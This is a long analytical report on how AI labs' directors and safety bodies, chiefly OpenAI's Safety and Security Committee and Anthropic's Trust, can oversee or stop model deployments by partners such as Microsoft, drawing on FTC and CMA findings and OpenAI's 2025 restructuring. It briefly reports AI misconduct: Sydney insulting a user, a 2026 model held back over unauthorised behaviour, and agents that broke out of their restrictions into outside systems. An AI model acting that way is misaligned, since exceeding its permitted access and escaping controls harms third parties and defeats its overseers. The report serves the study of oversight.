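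The special share held by the founders will disappear once most of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once. If someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

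Amazon, Google and Microsoft have little part in this because strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock. A partner that wanted to weaken the Trust would have to persuade the founders. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the buyer generally gets voting rights.

### Whether the Trust could stop a partner's test

The certificate also gives the Trust advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to prevent the transfer.

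Suppose Anthropic delivers a new version of Claude to Amazon's cloud, and a few months later Amazon's engineers want to try it in a shopping assistant in one country. If placing a model on a partner's servers counts as a transfer, which is unclear, the trustees would hear about the delivery, but before anyone had planned the test. The test would not move the model, so it would probably not require a second notice. The trustees and directors would then learn of the test only if somebody decided to tell them, as happened with OpenAI's directors and the India test.

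Anthropic's directors may have better protection in the contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, if these require a partner to get the lab's consent before a public test, or at least to report the test. Anthropic's own safety rules are a weaker safeguard because they bind a partner only if the partner has agreed to them. The trustees do have some influence over those rules, since Anthropic promised when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that any changes would need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust.

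### Microsoft and Inflection

A partner can also bypass a lab's directors by hiring its staff, as Microsoft did in March 2024 with Inflection, which had made the chatbot Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and most of his colleagues went with him. Microsoft also obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million.

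Microsoft and Inflection had close ties. Microsoft had invested in Inflection in 2023, and Reid Hoffman, an Inflection co-founder, was a Microsoft director. He had earlier sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time.

Inflection continued to exist, with its own directors and intellectual property, and kept the right to license its models to others. But the people who understood the models now worked for Microsoft, so Inflection's board would have had trouble judging any use Microsoft made of them. A board cannot stop employees from resigning, though it can refuse to sell the company or license its technology. OpenAI's directors had learned this four months earlier, when Satya Nadella offered jobs to their whole staff.

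Similar deals followed. Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept in June 2024, and in August Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who ran Character.AI. FTC staff quote the New York Times, which described such deals as "effectively swallowing the start-up" without becoming its owner. Companies may favour these deals partly because US law requires them to notify the authorities before completing a large merger, but the requirement does not clearly cover a job offer combined with a licence. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid this requirement. No public case appears to have followed.

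### What the FTC staff found

The FTC sent its compulsory orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act in January 2024, and the two labs and their three partners supplied documents until September. Each company had to describe any oversight rights it held and its influence over its partner, including over decisions to launch or discontinue products.

FTC staff found that at least one agreement allowed the partner's executives to advise the lab, and that partners had used such rights to varying degrees. A lab's directors can still refuse the advice. Parity terms constrain them more. One partner sought parity on models and prices, and equal pay for the salespeople who sold the models. A lab that has agreed to such terms can withhold a model from all its customers, but it cannot easily release the model to others and deny it to a partner whose plans worry the directors.

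The staff used the term "circular spending" for investment money that labs return to the investor through cloud contracts. The documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and the contracts as linked, although one partner had claimed publicly that separate teams decided on each. One partner listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for its deal. If an investment comes with such a commitment, a lab's directors can't freely use the money to reduce the lab's dependence on the investor.

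Partners also learned a lot about the labs. One saw weekly figures on its lab's revenue, and a document shows that a board received revenue forecasts for a partner company. At least one partner planned to train its own models on the output of its lab's models. Another called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. FTC staff worried that this access might help partners compete with the labs they had funded, and one partner noted that its lab still saw it as a threat.

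The FTC's most important finding for tests like the one in India, given in a single sentence, is that several partnerships gave the partner access to core technologies such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell them. The FTC studied only three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's partners must have had this kind of access. The right to test may have belonged to Microsoft alone, but the deletions make it impossible to tell.

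The FTC sent orders to the labs as well as the partners, so OpenAI and Anthropic had to describe any oversight rights they held over the companies that funded them. The published findings mention board seats, advice and notice for partners, but no right for a lab's directors to hear about a partner's tests. This omission is weak evidence that no such right existed, because the FTC staff were interested in competition and may have seen no reason to include a safety clause. In a blog post about the study, the FTC asked how partners share information among their cloud, investment and AI development teams, and left the question open. A lab would need to know the answer before relying on its usual contacts at a partner to tell it about a test.

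Two of the commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". The study had taken less than a year and covered only three deals, and the staff wrote that they could not assess the effect on competition. Ferguson also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology firms did not control AI labs in order to weaken competition.

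His objection is reasonable for the staff's predictions about chips and talent, but it does not affect their findings about what partners could see and use, because those came from the companies' documents.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested that the FTC might look at whether contracts between such companies contain design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. Her concern was censorship, but a contract term on safety would work in the same way. If a partner can tell a lab how a product must behave, a lab can in principle make a safety review a condition of using its model.

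Ferguson became the FTC's chair three days after signing his dissent. The study does not appear to have led to an order to change any of the three partnerships. The Department of Justice did seek one in its case against Google's search monopoly, asking the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its holdings in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of new investments instead.

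### Material influence and control in UK law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further than the FTC, because it reached formal decisions on particular deals. It can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have ceased to be distinct, but this does not require one to buy the other. UK law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence means that an investor can affect a company's commercial policy without being able to dictate it.
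- De facto control means that the investor can in practice decide the policy, although it lacks a majority of the votes.
- A controlling interest normally means that it has more than half of the votes.

If an investor moves from one level to a higher one, the CMA can treat the change as a new merger.

The CMA usually looks first at an investor's votes. Important changes to a UK company need 75 per cent of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than 25 per cent can block them. A smaller holding may be enough if other shareholders don't vote. For example, if the owners of only 60 per cent of the shares vote, a shareholder with 20 per cent casts a third of the votes. The CMA's guidance allows it to examine any holding of 15 per cent or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It also considers board seats, contracts and whether the company depends on the investor for money or supplies. These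 factors are essential for AI partnerships because the technology firms usually have few votes or none.

A deal must also be large enough in the UK. In 2024 this generally meant that the target had UK sales of more than £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service. The CMA considers whether the deal might substantially reduce competition only after settling these questions.

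### The four decisions

The CMA applied these tests to the two Anthropic investments, the OpenAI partnership and the Inflection deal.

| Deal | Date of decision | Finding on control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired part of a business | A merger, but no realistic threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Too small in the UK to review |
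| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | No new merger to review |

Of the four deals, the CMA treated only Inflection's as a merger. Microsoft had not bought the company, but the CMA found that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business. It cleared the deal because few people in the UK used Inflection's chatbot and Inflection's models were not especially strong competitors. Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger but could not review it because Inflection did so little business in Germany.

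The Amazon decision depended on size. Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's sales have grown enormously since then, so Amazon's first $4 billion investment might well meet the size tests today, even if Amazon's rights were the same.

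The CMA did examine Google's influence over Anthropic and found too little to treat their partnership as a merger. Google had no voting shares or board seat, and Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon. This finding is the clearest support for Anthropic's decision to have more than one partner.

The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI took longest. It asked for comments in December 2023, soon after Altman's return, partly because Microsoft may have had a part in his reinstatement. Fifteen months later, it decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but that this had never risen to de facto control. By then OpenAI had won some freedom to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA normally has about four months to act once a completed deal is public, so it was years too late to review the 2019 change. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's work on mergers, warned that the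 decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In 2024, the European Commission had also reviewed Microsoft's investment and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

### Why a lab may be unable to refuse a partner even without a merger

The CMA examined whether a partner could influence the lab's business. Whether a lab's directors can refuse a test depends instead on the lab's control over how the partner uses a model. A partner with no influence over the lab may still have a licence that lets it run the test.

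Google could have no votes at Anthropic, no director on its board and no power over its commercial policy, and still hold a contractual right to test Claude in a Google product. Anthropic's directors would then be independent of Google but unable to refuse the test, because they would have given up that power when the company signed the contract. Conversely, a lab that relies heavily on one partner might have a contract that requires its directors' consent before every public test. The partner would probably have material influence over the lab but would still need the board's approval for each test.

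Control in merger law also concerns a company's policy as a whole. OpenAI could set its own prices, hire whom it liked and sell to Microsoft's competitors, all of which counts against de facto control by Microsoft, and still have no say over one copy of GPT-4 on Microsoft's servers. A competition authority would have little reason to pursue this, because an unreviewed chatbot in a single country may be unsafe without making any market less competitive.

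According to the CMA, Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI during the India test but did not control it. Microsoft could run the test without that control because it already had OpenAI's model and a product to put it in.

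## 2023 to 2025: OpenAI's safety committee and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 after losing confidence in him, and within days almost the whole staff threatened to leave. Over the next two years OpenAI gave its directors milder powers, so they can now reverse a manager's decision about a model's safety, or delay the model's release, without removing the chief executive. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made some of these powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

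### The December 2023 framework

A month after the firing, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. They would rate it twice, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

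Managers would make the decisions, and the directors could reverse them. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* treated this power as the main news, but OpenAI's promises to keep the directors informed probably mattered more, because directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about. The team that tested the models would send a monthly report to the directors as well as to managers. OpenAI also said that the directors would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask". Helen Toner had found out that Altman's count of safety approvals was wrong only because she asked for the papers, which she would not have needed to do under this promise.

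Partners come up once, in a list of possible safeguards that includes "alerting distribution partners", meaning that OpenAI might warn a partner about a dangerous model. OpenAI did not mention any duty for partners to tell it what they were doing with such a model.

### A committee that can delay a release

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of four directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was also the default decision-maker on safety, so he would have been helping to review his own decisions.

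OpenAI corrected this in September. Altman left the committee, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. Kolter's appointment also gave the board a technical expert, which Toner and Tasha McCauley had spent a year trying to get.

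The committee's first known review was of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 when it announced the committee's new powers. The board resolution defining those powers is dated 15 September 2024, one day before the announcement, so the committee probably did much of this review while it could only make recommendations. OpenAI has not published the resolution.

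### How a safety finding reaches the directors

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new version concentrates on "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose that OpenAI has trained a model that might be able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the finding travels like this:

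1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
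3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, and how much risk would remain.
4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
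6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from managers. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

Managers can also decide without the advisory group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They also appoint its members and chair for one-year terms. The group still has some use, because a chief executive who overrules a written warning leaves evidence for the directors to find. But until the sixth step, only the chief executive and their subordinates handle the finding.

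The new version also gives directors weaker rights to information than the old one.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | The same |
| Power to reverse it | Board | Board |
| Regular report to directors | Monthly | None mentioned |
| Safety documents | Managers send them unasked | Directors can require them |
| Choice of advisory group | Managers, after consulting the board | Managers |

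The change is smaller than it looks in the table, because OpenAI separately promised in September 2024 that the committee would receive regular reports on its models, including after release. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) again described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". However, OpenAI's managers write the reports and presumably decide which releases count as major, and in 2022 they treated ChatGPT as a minor release.

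Employees can still ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. These rights are worth keeping, since a director learned about the India test from an employee.

### Who owns OpenAI Group and who appoints its directors

OpenAI's first plan for a new structure would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing it in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

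Investors' profits no longer have a cap. Instead, everyone holds ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 per cent, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. OpenAI valued Microsoft's holding at about $135 billion and the Foundation's at about $130 billion, both of which put the value of the whole company at about $500 billion.

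The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps. Besides its shares, it received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, such a rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that outsiders cannot judge the exchange because OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or the details of the latest caps. The critics also worry that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee when it considers a release.

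Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI Group than the Foundation does, but only the Foundation can appoint directors, through a special class of shares. It can also remove them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about nine tenths of all the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. Microsoft could therefore block such a removal but could not carry one out alone, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

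The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group consist mostly of the same people. At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. By October 2026 a second director was to serve only the Foundation. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports the appointment of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). These three bring the total to eleven. OpenAI's critics at OpenAI Report Card count nine of the eleven on both boards. If they are right, OpenAI has exactly the two separate directors that Delaware requires as a minimum.

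### What the attorneys general required

Attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities are meant to benefit. Jennings's office noted that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity". Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the restructuring in court and that he had secured concessions on safety. A signed agreement sets out these concessions (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

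The most unusual condition is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. A director who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty on both when the question is whether a model is safe to release. This removes much of the legal conflict between the two roles, but only if the directors recognise a question as one of safety. A decision to start selling a model in a new country, for example, could easily be presented to them as a commercial matter.

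The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order protective measures or halt a release even when the model has passed the framework's thresholds. This power is broad on paper, since the committee could stop a model for a danger that the framework doesn't track.

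As chair of the safety committee, Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He must receive whatever information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. OpenAI must warn California of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The conditions cover OpenAI and the companies it controls (its "controlled affiliates"), which don't include Microsoft. Neither attorney general mentioned tests by a partner, understandably, since they were reviewing a charity's control over its own business. Both also relied on information OpenAI supplied, and Bonta's office states in the agreement that it knows of no contrary facts.

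### The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and signed a new contract with OpenAI on the same day. The contract extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be the first company offered OpenAI's computing contracts. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

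The companies' new agreement also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Previously, OpenAI could declare this on its own, at least in principle. The panel's verification would end OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud also lasted only until AGI.

An outside panel was a sensible way to settle a dispute in which both companies had billions of dollars at stake, but its job was to judge how capable a model was, not whether it was safe. The companies did not say in their announcement who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members or how they would test a model. They dropped the arrangement six months later, and no account of the restructuring describes the panel reaching a decision.

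The most important change for the safety of later models was probably that Microsoft's licence now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not define the guardrails, which might be limits on who can use a model, a review before each launch, or just strong protection against theft. In the announcement, OpenAI also did not say whether it or Microsoft would decide if the guardrails were adequate. The phrase seems to apply only to models developed after AGI, so it would not cover an unfinished pre-AGI model like the one Microsoft tested in India.

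Microsoft also kept its rights to the weights of OpenAI's models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Until 2030 at the latest, Microsoft's research rights also covered models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Microsoft might therefore get access to a model that OpenAI had decided to keep inside the company, though it would not necessarily have the right to offer that model to the public.

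### Would the committee hear about a partner's test?

Under OpenAI's published rules, the committee probably would not hear about a limited test that a partner runs. The 2025 framework applies to every frontier model that "we plan to deploy externally", and "we" means OpenAI. One could argue that handing a model to Microsoft is itself an external deployment, or that a partner's new product is a significant change in how people use the model, which also calls for a review. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but only if someone brings them to it, and in 2022 Microsoft had not submitted the test even to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). OpenAI does not explain in either version of the framework how its own process fits with the DSB's.

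Even if the advisory group learned of the test, someone would still have to tell the committee, whose briefings cover major releases. A chatbot trial in one country is unlikely to count as major. Kolter's seat as an observer helps only if OpenAI Group's directors know about the test, and they get their information from the same managers.

OpenAI might instead find out by accident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets Californian and European law, lists user complaints, the press and activity outside its own platforms among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. This is roughly how the public learned about Sydney. Problems found this way come to light after people have already used the model, and in India that took months.

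The thresholds in the 2025 framework concern harms such as the deaths of thousands of people, and Sydney's insults fell far short of that. The version of GPT-4 in India could have stayed below every threshold and still told Deepa Gupta that he was irrelevant and doomed. The committee could take a broader view. In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said, "we're not just talking about existential concerns here", and described the committee's subject as the whole range of safety and security issues with widely used AI. Under the attorneys general's conditions, the committee could act on a concern about behavior like Sydney's if someone reported it to them.

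The new arrangements would have handled some of OpenAI's internal failures better. When Altman and Murati disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, each could cite the company's lawyers. Today the advisory group would decide. It might well have exempted Turbo, because OpenAI now says that a model derived from one below the high threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, but the group would have considered the question and recorded its decision. Altman's claim that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 would also be easier to check, since the committee can require the documents and Kolter has the training to understand them, though the committee would still have to suspect that something was wrong.

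### Could the committee stop a model the partner already has?

Before OpenAI delivers a model to Microsoft, the committee has a good case for blocking the delivery. Its approval right covers OpenAI Group's actions on safety, and sending Microsoft an unreviewed model is surely such an action. Microsoft might reply that its contract entitles it to the model, and a breach could be expensive. But directors deciding a question of safety are not allowed to weigh shareholders' losses. They could consider only whether losing Microsoft's cooperation would harm the mission.

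The committee has much less power over a model once OpenAI has delivered it to Microsoft. Suppose Microsoft receives a model in March, and in April OpenAI's staff find that it can help people attack computer networks, so the committee halts the release. OpenAI Group has to obey, so the model doesn't appear in ChatGPT. The order does not directly bind Microsoft, which has made no promise to the attorneys general and isn't controlled by OpenAI. Whether Microsoft must also stop using the model depends on its licence. If the licence allows Microsoft to use only models that OpenAI has released, or lets OpenAI recall a dangerous one, the committee can have OpenAI enforce that term. The companies have not announced any such term for ordinary models.

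The committee could still put pressure on Microsoft by forbidding OpenAI's engineers to help with the product or by holding back the next version of the model. Microsoft would probably listen in most cases, because it would not want to be the company that released a model its maker had judged unsafe. In February 2023, however, Microsoft launched the new Bing despite OpenAI's advice to go more slowly.

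### Has the committee ever halted a release?

There is no documented case of the committee using its power to halt or delay a model. It reviewed o1, and OpenAI released o1.

The nearest thing to an example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026 because of concerns raised by its researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain is a manager, and Beaumont attributes the decision to OpenAI and its researchers, not the directors. The committee may have had a part in it, or managers may have expected the committee to object and acted first. Such a power can be useful even if it is never used, but outsiders would find it hard to tell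 whether managers respect the committee or it simply never objects.

Sizov describes the committee as having the final say over whether OpenAI releases a model. This goes a little beyond the company's own framework, in which the chief executive decides and the directors can intervene, though the approval right that California required comes close to a final say. If the committee has that power, it also shares responsibility for the models OpenAI released in 2026, including ones whose agents broke out of their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents by early September.

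### Are the directors independent enough?

In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board argues that the business and the nonprofit now succeed together. As OpenAI Group becomes more valuable, so do the Foundation's shares, which gives the Foundation more money to spend on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. He calls the structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI defends the overlapping boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because OpenAI's old directors knew too little about the company, and people who sit on the company's board should know more than a separate group of charity trustees would.

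But Kolter's position shows that directors can stay informed about OpenAI Group without sitting on its board. He observes its board meetings and receives its board papers, though he sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI could have given the committee's other members the same role. At the restructuring, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all sat on both boards. If the committee's membership had not changed since 2024, three of its four members were also responsible for OpenAI Group's commercial success on matters other than safety.

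Robert Weissman, an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman was an attempt to do so, but it failed and most of the directors behind it lost their seats, which on balance supports Weissman's argument. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* takes a milder view, noting that the nonprofit gained a veto over new models but that the safeguards' effectiveness is uncertain.

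Not For Private Gain offers more detailed criticism, though it considers the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. The critics doubt that even conscientious directors can keep two sets of duties separate. OpenAI must give directors annual training on this, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies, and the critics believe that some members have business relationships with OpenAI through other companies. They also argue that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, their power to appoint and dismiss OpenAI Group's board would provide little oversight.

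The 2026 appointments give some support to both sides. The two bank executives are useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but they are not obvious choices for judging whether a model is dangerous. Christiano is an obvious choice for that work. He helped invent the method of training models with human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten the people who make them. When he joined the safety committee, he said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the board was not looking only for agreeable members.

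The committee's shortage of time may be a bigger problem than its members' loyalties. They are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and the critics asked OpenAI to give them full-time staff and outside experts. Bonta's agreement already requires OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation whatever employees and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would eventually return to the managers whose decisions they had been checking, so the committee would also need a few people of its own. One of them could keep a list of every unreleased model that Microsoft holds and regularly ask what Microsoft is doing with each.

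## 2026: Looser contracts and the review of models that partners ship

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their October 2025 agreement to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud services, has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's directors therefore depend less on Microsoft than the directors who fired Altman did. But more companies can now offer OpenAI's models to the public, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI mentions their joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), in its 2026 safety framework.

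### The April 2026 amendment

The amendment was at least the third change to the contract since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this could breach their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* takes this account from The Information and adds that Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, so Microsoft was partly permitting something OpenAI had already started to arrange.

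The terms below come from OpenAI's announcements in October 2025 and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), except for the 20 per cent figure, which The Decoder reports.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sale of model access to developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with a few exceptions | On any cloud, but products appear first on Microsoft's |
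| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verified AGI | To 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | 20 per cent of its cloud sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Safety guardrails | For models developed after AGI | Not mentioned |

Developers use OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send requests to a model. Until April, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had the exclusive right to host the API, with some exceptions, such as for US national security customers. OpenAI can now offer it through any cloud provider, including Amazon and Google.

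Microsoft kept one advantage, which is that OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley paraphrases this as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, but the literal wording requires both. If Microsoft lacks a capability but wants to add it, OpenAI may have to wait under the literal wording, while under Foley's reading it could go elsewhere.

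This term could limit what OpenAI's directors gain from having other distributors. If they withheld a new model from Microsoft until it agreed to a safety review, and the model had to appear on Azure first, OpenAI might be unable to sell it on Amazon's cloud in the meantime. The refusal would then cost OpenAI sales everywhere.

Payments between the companies now go only from OpenAI to Microsoft. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models on Azure, but now it keeps everything. It also collects its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 or until the payments reach a cap, which neither company has disclosed. The largest sum is probably OpenAI's spending on computing. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 26 times Microsoft's direct revenue from the whole partnership up to March 2025.

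When the companies dropped the AGI clause, OpenAI's directors lost the power to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. They also lost a financial reason to declare it early, because OpenAI's payments now continue whatever its technology can do.

It is less clear whether the safety guardrails are still required, since OpenAI did not mention them in April. The requirement may still be in the contract, because the companies amended their agreement rather than replaced it. But it applied to models developed after AGI, and the contract apparently no longer has a procedure for deciding when AGI has been achieved. Even if the requirement remains, it is hard to tell when Microsoft would have to use the guardrails.

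### Amazon and sales through several clouds

Amazon has promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, though it may never invest the full amount. The maximum is nearly four times the $13 billion Microsoft committed to OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and more than the $33 billion Amazon has paid or promised to Anthropic. Even the full $50 billion would buy less than a tenth of OpenAI Group, which was worth about $500 billion in October 2025 and has risen in value since. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, then worth about $130 billion, is now worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

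Amazon's shares do not let it choose directors, since only the Foundation can appoint them. Amazon matters more to oversight as a distributor. The right to sell a model on its cloud doesn't necessarily allow a company to put the model into its own products. Microsoft has both rights, but if Amazon could only resell OpenAI's models, it would need further permission before trying one in a shopping assistant.

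OpenAI's ability to stop a test also depends on who operates the model. If OpenAI ran the model on machines rented from Amazon, it could see how much people were using it and switch it off. If Amazon instead received a working copy and ran it, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India, OpenAI would need a contract term or Amazon's goodwill to stop a test. In the April announcement, OpenAI said only that it could serve customers on any cloud, which is compatible with either arrangement.

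A joint safety board is harder to run with several distributors. OpenAI and Microsoft needed one board with members from both companies. With Microsoft, Amazon and Google, OpenAI would need either a separate board for each or a single board on which the three could see one another's unreleased products. These companies compete to sell the same models, so they would probably refuse the single board.

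### Does the Deployment Safety Board still exist?

Neither company has announced that it closed the DSB, but there is no public sign that the board still reviews models. In October 2023, Microsoft described it as part of its work with OpenAI on new models. By 2026, the DSB was missing from two Microsoft documents where one would expect to find it: the *Frontier Governance Framework* and the account of release decisions in the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's own 2026 framework doesn't mention it either. Witnesses discussed the DSB at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, but they were describing events of 2022 and 2023.

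Most likely, the DSB has lapsed or does so little that Microsoft sees no point in describing it. In 2023 Microsoft used the DSB to show the UK government that it took safety seriously, and it would have had the same reason to mention an active board in a transparency report. The companies may instead have kept the DSB going in private under one of their contracts.

Each company now has its own review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders. Microsoft's product teams take their plans to the company's responsible AI specialists before a release. The teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with a little over 1,300 in 2024. That is about ten every working day, so Microsoft has automated the first step. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software selects the requirements that apply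 to it. Microsoft added quality checks, but how closely the specialists look at a product still depends partly on how its team describes it.

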